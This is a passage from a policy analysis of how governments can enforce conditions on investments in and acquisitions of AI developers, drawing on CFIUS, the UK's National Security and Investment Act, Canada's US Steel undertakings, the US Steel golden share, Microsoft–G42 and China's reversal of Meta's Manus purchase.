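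The Canadian government is also a Cohere customer. According to The Logic, the Communications Security Establishment, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber defence, has had a contract with the company. Cohere also works with defence contractors that sell or hope to sell to the Canadian armed forces. Security aims can be compatible with safety, since an intelligence agency has good reasons to want model weights protected from theft. But the agency may also want a capability that a release committee would hold back, and may prefer to keep that capability secret from everyone outside the government.

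*Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) quotes Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada as saying that Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies. The Deep Dive's *Canada To Fund AI Firms And Take Equity Stakes* adds that rivals may doubt whether the government chooses suppliers neutrally. The combination also affects safety, because a regulator that found a fault in Cohere's model would reduce the value of the government's own shares and embarrass the ministers who bought them.

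Several of these roles also bring influence that does not depend on votes. In a July 2025 memo that *Wired* published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states. He expected to give them no control, but worried that the hope of further investment could give them some "soft power" over the company. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September. Abu Dhabi is connected to OpenAI through MGX, which owns shares, and G42, which is building a large data centre in the Emirates for OpenAI's use. If MGX promised not to vote its shares, that would not limit any influence that comes from the data centre.

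A developer can limit this kind of influence by treating the whole state as one investor. Its agreement with the fund could bar the developer from signing any large contract with the same government or its companies without its independent directors' approval, and require it to publish the total value of such contracts each year. These duties fall on the developer, so immunity does not obstruct their enforcement. They would not stop a government from hinting that future orders depend on an early release, but they would show outsiders how much business the developer could lose by refusing.

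A change of government could also affect enforcement. Canada's next federal election is due by October 2029, before the 2030 targets. The Conservatives have asked for clearer terms, so a Conservative government might enforce Cohere's promises more strictly. It might also decide that the state should not own AI companies, and sell its shares. If only the government can enforce the promises, it could waive them as part of that sale. If a foundation had its own right to enforce the safety promise and a say over any waiver, that promise would remain enforceable after the state sold its shares.

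## What can government conditions on a deal enforce?

Canada negotiated its terms with Cohere as an investor. Many governments can also review the purchase of a sensitive company in which they have not invested, and officials who can block a sale can demand promises in return for approving it. A statute backs those promises with fines, court orders or a forced sale. The government also pays for enforcement, which a foundation with $25 million would struggle to do.

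### When a US filing is compulsory

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Most filings are voluntary, but eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires the parties to file at least 30 days before completion if a foreign government has a "substantial interest" in an investor that is acquiring a substantial interest in a US business dealing in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A large developer whose chatbot collects details of its users' health could qualify through that data alone.

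*Reflections on the Final CFIUS Regulations*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, gives two thresholds. The government must hold at least 49% of the votes in the investor, and the investor must acquire at least 25% of the business.

Suppose a state owns 60% of a fund, the fund owns 80% of an investment company, and that company buys 30% of the example developer. CFIUS treats a majority owner as holding 100%, so the parties must file, even though multiplying 60% by 80% gives the state only 48% of the investment company, just below the threshold. They must file even if the chain of companies puts the buyer outside state immunity. Investments by the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from this filing requirement.

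The state funds' stakes in Anthropic are far below 25%. CFIUS can still review a small investment if it brings a board seat, a right to observe board meetings or access to unpublished technical information. One of the rule's examples is a 4% stake with a board observer. The parties must file for such a stake only in some cases, mainly when the business makes technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor.

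### What a mitigation agreement contains

If CFIUS finds a risk, it can either refer the deal to the President, who may block it, or negotiate a mitigation agreement, often called a national security agreement. According to CFIUS, these agreements frequently provide for board oversight, controls on access to technology and data, limits on the foreign investor's rights, incident reporting and outside monitors. The company also appoints compliance staff, who must be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company present and must act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest of the United States. Members of a developer's safety committee normally owe no such duty to anyone outside the company.

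The Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each agreement through site inspections, reports and audits. GAO, the federal audit office, found in a 2024 report that staffing levels affected how well agencies could monitor agreements.

One enforcement case closely resembles the Ben & Jerry's dispute. A company had agreed to have a security director and a government security committee on its board. Its majority shareholders then had all the independent directors removed, which left the security director's post vacant and the committee defunct. The company paid an $8.5 million penalty in 2024. Unlike in the Ben & Jerry's dispute, a regulator could act without waiting for a director to sue.

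The largest penalty on CFIUS's published list is $60 million, which T-Mobile paid in 2024. The telecoms company had signed an agreement in 2018 over its merger with Sprint, then failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. The merger valued Sprint at about $26 billion when it was announced, so the penalty was around 0.2% of the price. CFIUS can now impose much larger penalties. Since December 2024, the maximum for breaching a new agreement has been $5 million, the value of the deal or the value of the violator's stake, whichever is greatest. For the example sale, the maximum is at least $5 billion.

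CFIUS can also reopen its review, ask a court for an injunction or negotiate a remedy. In another 2024 case, the parties failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when a purchase closed. The foreign acquirer agreed to give up its interest in that subsidiary, and the parties accepted an $18 million penalty. An acquirer that copied a developer's model weights to the wrong company on the day the deal closed could face a similar outcome.

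Under the second Trump administration, policy has moved away from long agreements. In February 2025 the President told agencies to stop using open-ended mitigation and to prefer specific actions that a company can finish by a set date. According to Freshfields' *After the mitigation boom* (2026), hundreds of older agreements are still in force, and new rules give investors a chance to amend or end them. MLex (2026) reported in September that site inspections had fallen and that companies could ask for waivers. An agreement to keep a safety team for five years would have an end date, but it would need continuing supervision, which the administration wants to reduce.

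### The UK's screening law

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* applies to buyers of every nationality, so a UK minister could review the sale of an English developer to another British company. Mills & Reeve's *NSIA annual report 2025/26* (2026) notes that 52% of the deals the government examined in depth that year had a buyer with British links. In the US, CFIUS has no power over a sale to an American company under American control, so it would not review a purchase of Anthropic by Meta.

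Notice is compulsory in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* (2026) explains that the buyer must notify the government when its stake passes 25% or 50% or reaches 75%, or when it gains the power to pass or block shareholder resolutions. A purchase that needs approval is void if it goes ahead without it.

The AI sector currently covers companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. The UK government's March 2026 consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), announced a narrower focus on companies that create or modify AI systems. Companies that only use licensed AI would mostly no longer be covered. The government also promised to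 reconsider which kinds of AI testing to include. Some respondents had suggested keeping safety and security testing of frontier models. If the government does so, the sale of a company that evaluates models might need approval too. The changes require secondary legislation, which was still outstanding in late September, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*.

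The Act also covers some deals that don't change who owns the developer. *Economic Security and the NSIA 2021* (Scott, 2026) notes that the government can review the acquisition of assets such as source code and algorithms. In July 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. It could review a licence like the one Microsoft took from Inflection in the same way, but companies don't have to notify the government of asset deals, so officials might have to discover the deal themselves. The Act probably wouldn't cover hiring away the developer's researchers.

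### UK orders and penalties

After calling in a deal, the government has 30 working days to examine it. It can extend this by 45 working days, and then further if the acquirer agrees. It can then impose a final order if the minister is satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the change of control creates a risk to national security. The order's terms must be necessary and proportionate. They can require or forbid particular actions and appoint a supervisor. When an Indian conglomerate bought a large stake in the telecoms company BT, for example, the order required BT to set up a national security committee.

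Breaking an order is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Instead of prosecuting, the minister can impose a penalty of up to £10 million or 5% of the business's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an acquirer with a turnover of £100 billion, the limit is £5 billion, and a separate penalty could add as much as £100 million a day until it complied. Under section 48 of the Act, the minister can also ask a court for an injunction, even against someone outside the UK.

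The government uses these powers selectively. According to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, called in 60 deals and made nine final orders. Only one order blocked a deal completely, and the other eight imposed conditions. The Act's large maximum fines are untested. Mills & Reeve report that officials identified 42 possible cases of buyers completing a purchase without approval, but have never imposed a penalty under the Act.

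Judges have so far supported the government when investors challenged its orders. In *FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor*, a company set up by funds backed by the Chinese state challenged a November 2024 order to sell its stake in a chip designer. The High Court judge criticised the written reasons as "largely formulaic", but upheld the order in 2025. Scott notes reports from early 2026 that the sale had still not happened. Any new buyer may also need approval, which slows a forced sale.

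### Canada's case against US Steel

The best test of a buyer's promises to a government is the 2007 purchase of Stelco, a steelmaker based in Hamilton, Ontario, by the American company US Steel for about C$1.1 billion. Under the Investment Canada Act, a foreign buyer of a large Canadian company has to persuade the responsible minister that the purchase is likely to be of net benefit to Canada. US Steel gave 31 undertakings, including promises that for three years it would raise production at the Canadian plants by at least 10% and employ an average of at least 3,105 people there.

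Demand for steel collapsed in the financial crisis, and by the spring of 2009 US Steel had shut most of its Canadian operations. The minister demanded that the company keep its promises. When it did not satisfy him, the government sued US Steel in the Federal Court in July 2009, its first suit against an investor under the Act. The government asked the court to order the company to comply and to impose a penalty of C$10,000 a day for each of the two broken promises.

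US Steel blamed the recession. It also argued that the penalties were severe enough to entitle it to the protections of a criminal trial, including the presumption of innocence. The Federal Court rejected that argument in June 2010 because the penalties were meant to make investors comply rather than to punish a crime. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed in May 2011, and in November the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case. By then the three-year undertakings had been over for a year, and no court had decided whether the recession excused US Steel.

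The parties settled in December 2011. US Steel agreed to keep operating in Hamilton and at its Lake Erie plant until 2015, invest another C$50 million and give C$3 million to local communities. It did not have to restore the 3,105 jobs. In October 2013 it announced that it would permanently end steelmaking at Hamilton, where the blast furnace had been idle since 2010. A year later its Canadian subsidiary sought protection from creditors.

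The courts confirmed that a government can sue over such undertakings in civil proceedings, but the penalties were weak. Two breaches at C$10,000 a day come to C$7.3 million a year, or about 0.7% of what US Steel had paid for Stelco. Running steelworks without enough customers could easily have cost more. Canada raised the limit to C$25,000 a day in 2024, so the same two breaches would cost C$18.25 million a year. An AI company that expected to earn $2 billion from releasing a model would still find that cheap, so the government would need a quick court order.

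The Canadian guidelines also say the government will not hold investors responsible for failures clearly due to factors beyond their control. A developer's new owner could use this argument to excuse missing a commitment on computing power if its supplier failed to deliver chips. The UK Takeover Panel does not accept such a general excuse in a post-offer undertaking.

### The golden share in US Steel

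In 2025 US Steel was itself the target of a foreign purchase. President Biden had blocked its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in January, but President Trump allowed it in June. Nippon Steel signed a national security agreement with the US government that included about $11 billion of investment by 2028. US Steel also issued the government a single "golden share", which has no right to profits but comes with vetoes written into the company's charter. Without the government's consent, US Steel may not:

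- reduce, waive or delay the promised investment;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad;
- transfer production or jobs outside the United States;
- close or idle certain plants before agreed dates, apart from ordinary temporary stoppages;
- make certain acquisitions and decisions about buying materials abroad.

The government can also appoint one independent director. Trump exercises the consent rights while he is President, and the Treasury and Commerce departments take over after that.

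In the Stelco case, Canada had to show, after the plants had closed, that US Steel had broken a promise. The golden share lets the US government refuse permission beforehand, without having to prove any loss. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to press reports, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company's chief executive that the government would use its veto, and US Steel dropped the plan within days.

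None of the US Steel vetoes concerns the safety of the company's products, but the example developer could issue a similar share with a veto over releasing any model above the risk threshold. The acquirer could not vote the share away after completion, as it could most charter rules. However, the share would give the decision to one officeholder, whose consent the acquirer could win by offering something unrelated to safety, such as a new data centre in a politically important state.

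### Microsoft's agreement with G42

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States, so it had no obvious role when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, in April 2024. The US government still had leverage because G42 wanted advanced American chips, which need export licences. US officials were worried about G42's ties to China, and the company had begun removing equipment made by Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

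Microsoft took a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the companies, which developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. They described it as binding and said it covered compliance with rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London.

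London arbitration lets Microsoft avoid suing G42, an Emirati company, in the Emirates, but it also makes Microsoft responsible for enforcing the agreement. Microsoft owns part of G42 and sells it cloud services, so it may not want to accuse G42 of a breach. The US government can pressure both companies by refusing further chip licences, though that threat weakens once the chips have arrived.

This arrangement comes closest to addressing AI safety of the government-backed ones described here, because it mentions responsible AI. But the companies have not published its text, so outsiders cannot tell whether "responsible" refers to specific tests or is as vague as the third promise in the example sale. G42 has also published a safety framework, which it can change.

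### China's order to undo the purchase of Manus

Manus makes AI agents that carry out tasks such as market research and coding. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China. After an American venture capital firm led a $75 million investment in 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after the announcement. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports. In spring 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) links the order to China's efforts to keep AI talent and intellectual property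 from American companies.

*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using Manus's product, while the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It said it would delete the data that certain users had generated since the acquisition on 29 December. Those users had until 23 August to make copies, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the outcome a rare unwinding of a high-profile technology deal.

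Meta was American and Manus was by then Singaporean, so a developer cannot assume that moving its headquarters takes it beyond the reach of the country where it began. The case also shows how much power a government can have after a deal closes, when the target's former board has none. But an order to unwind cannot remove what Meta's engineers learned from Manus in the months between completion and the order. If the target were a frontier developer, the acquirer might also have copied the model weights, and outsiders would find it hard to confirm that it had deleted every copy.

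China's reported aims were unrelated to whether Meta would run Manus safely. If Meta had promised the sellers that it would fund safety research, China's order would have ended Meta's ownership and probably made that promise pointless.

### National security and AI safety

CFIUS and the UK minister may impose a condition only to address a national security risk that the deal creates or increases. They may not impose one merely because it would make AI safer. CFIUS must also find that other laws are not enough to address the risk. If the example developer's models would be equally dangerous under any owner, the sale has not created or increased the danger.

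Some safety risks do fit the test. Suppose the developer has held back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a foreign acquirer plans to publish the model's weights. The change of owner creates a threat to the public, which any government would regard as a security matter. A minister could reasonably make the release promise a condition of the sale. Controls that protect model weights from theft would be even easier to justify, because investment screening already focuses on sensitive technology reaching an adversary.

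The promise to spend 10% of computing power on safety is harder to defend as necessary and proportionate. The minister might have to limit it to research on weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control over models used by the armed forces, and would find it difficult to include work on whether a chatbot deceives its users or encourages self-harm. A promise of "responsible development" would fail because CFIUS wants measures it can verify and monitor.

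"National security" can be interpreted broadly, though. The UK Act does not define it, and Scott describes conditions on the sale of a recruitment consultancy, which few people would think of as a security business. A government that came to see uncontrolled AI as a threat to the country could impose many safety conditions under its existing powers. Canada's net benefit test is already broader, because it lets the minister consider effects on employment, technology and national policy. A foreign buyer of Cohere could offer a safety undertaking under that test, but a Canadian buyer would not need to.

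Security conditions can also work against safety. A foreign acquirer might have to keep the target's research from its own staff, even when they include the people best able to find a fault in the model. A mitigation agreement could also restrict outside evaluators' access on security grounds. Sellers who expect such terms should ask the government to approve named evaluators before the deal closes.

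### Waivers, secrecy and who can act

The government that imposes a condition can drop it. The UK minister must keep every final order under review and may change or revoke it. CFIUS can agree to amend or end a mitigation agreement, as its recent invitations to companies show. Former shareholders may have accepted a lower price partly because they expected the government to hold the acquirer to its promises, but they cannot veto a waiver. An acquirer could agree to strict terms under one administration and ask the next one to release it from them.

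Secrecy makes a waiver harder to notice. CFIUS agreements are normally confidential. BNN Bloomberg's *US watchdog CFIUS discloses $60 million fine against T-Mobile* (2024) reported that CFIUS broke with past practice by naming the company it had fined. When the UK government makes, changes or revokes a final order, it must publish a notice summarizing the terms and reasons, but it may leave out anything that would harm commercial interests or national security. It need not publish anything about a deal before making an order, according to its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022).

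Employees and the public can usually only complain. CFIUS accepts tips from anyone by email, so a safety researcher could report a breach if they know what the agreement requires. In the UK, only the minister can bring a civil claim to enforce an order. The steelworkers' union in Hamilton objected to Canada's settlement with US Steel, but only the government could seek an order enforcing the undertakings, and it had decided to stop seeking one.

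The sellers can reduce this dependence by putting the same promises in the deal agreement and giving a foundation the right to enforce them. If the government later waived its conditions, the private promises would stay in force unless a new order required the acquirer to do the opposite. The sellers should do this before the government drafts its terms, because a UK final order can forbid people to disclose its contents. Sellers under such a ban could not show the foundation the wording they wanted it to enforce.
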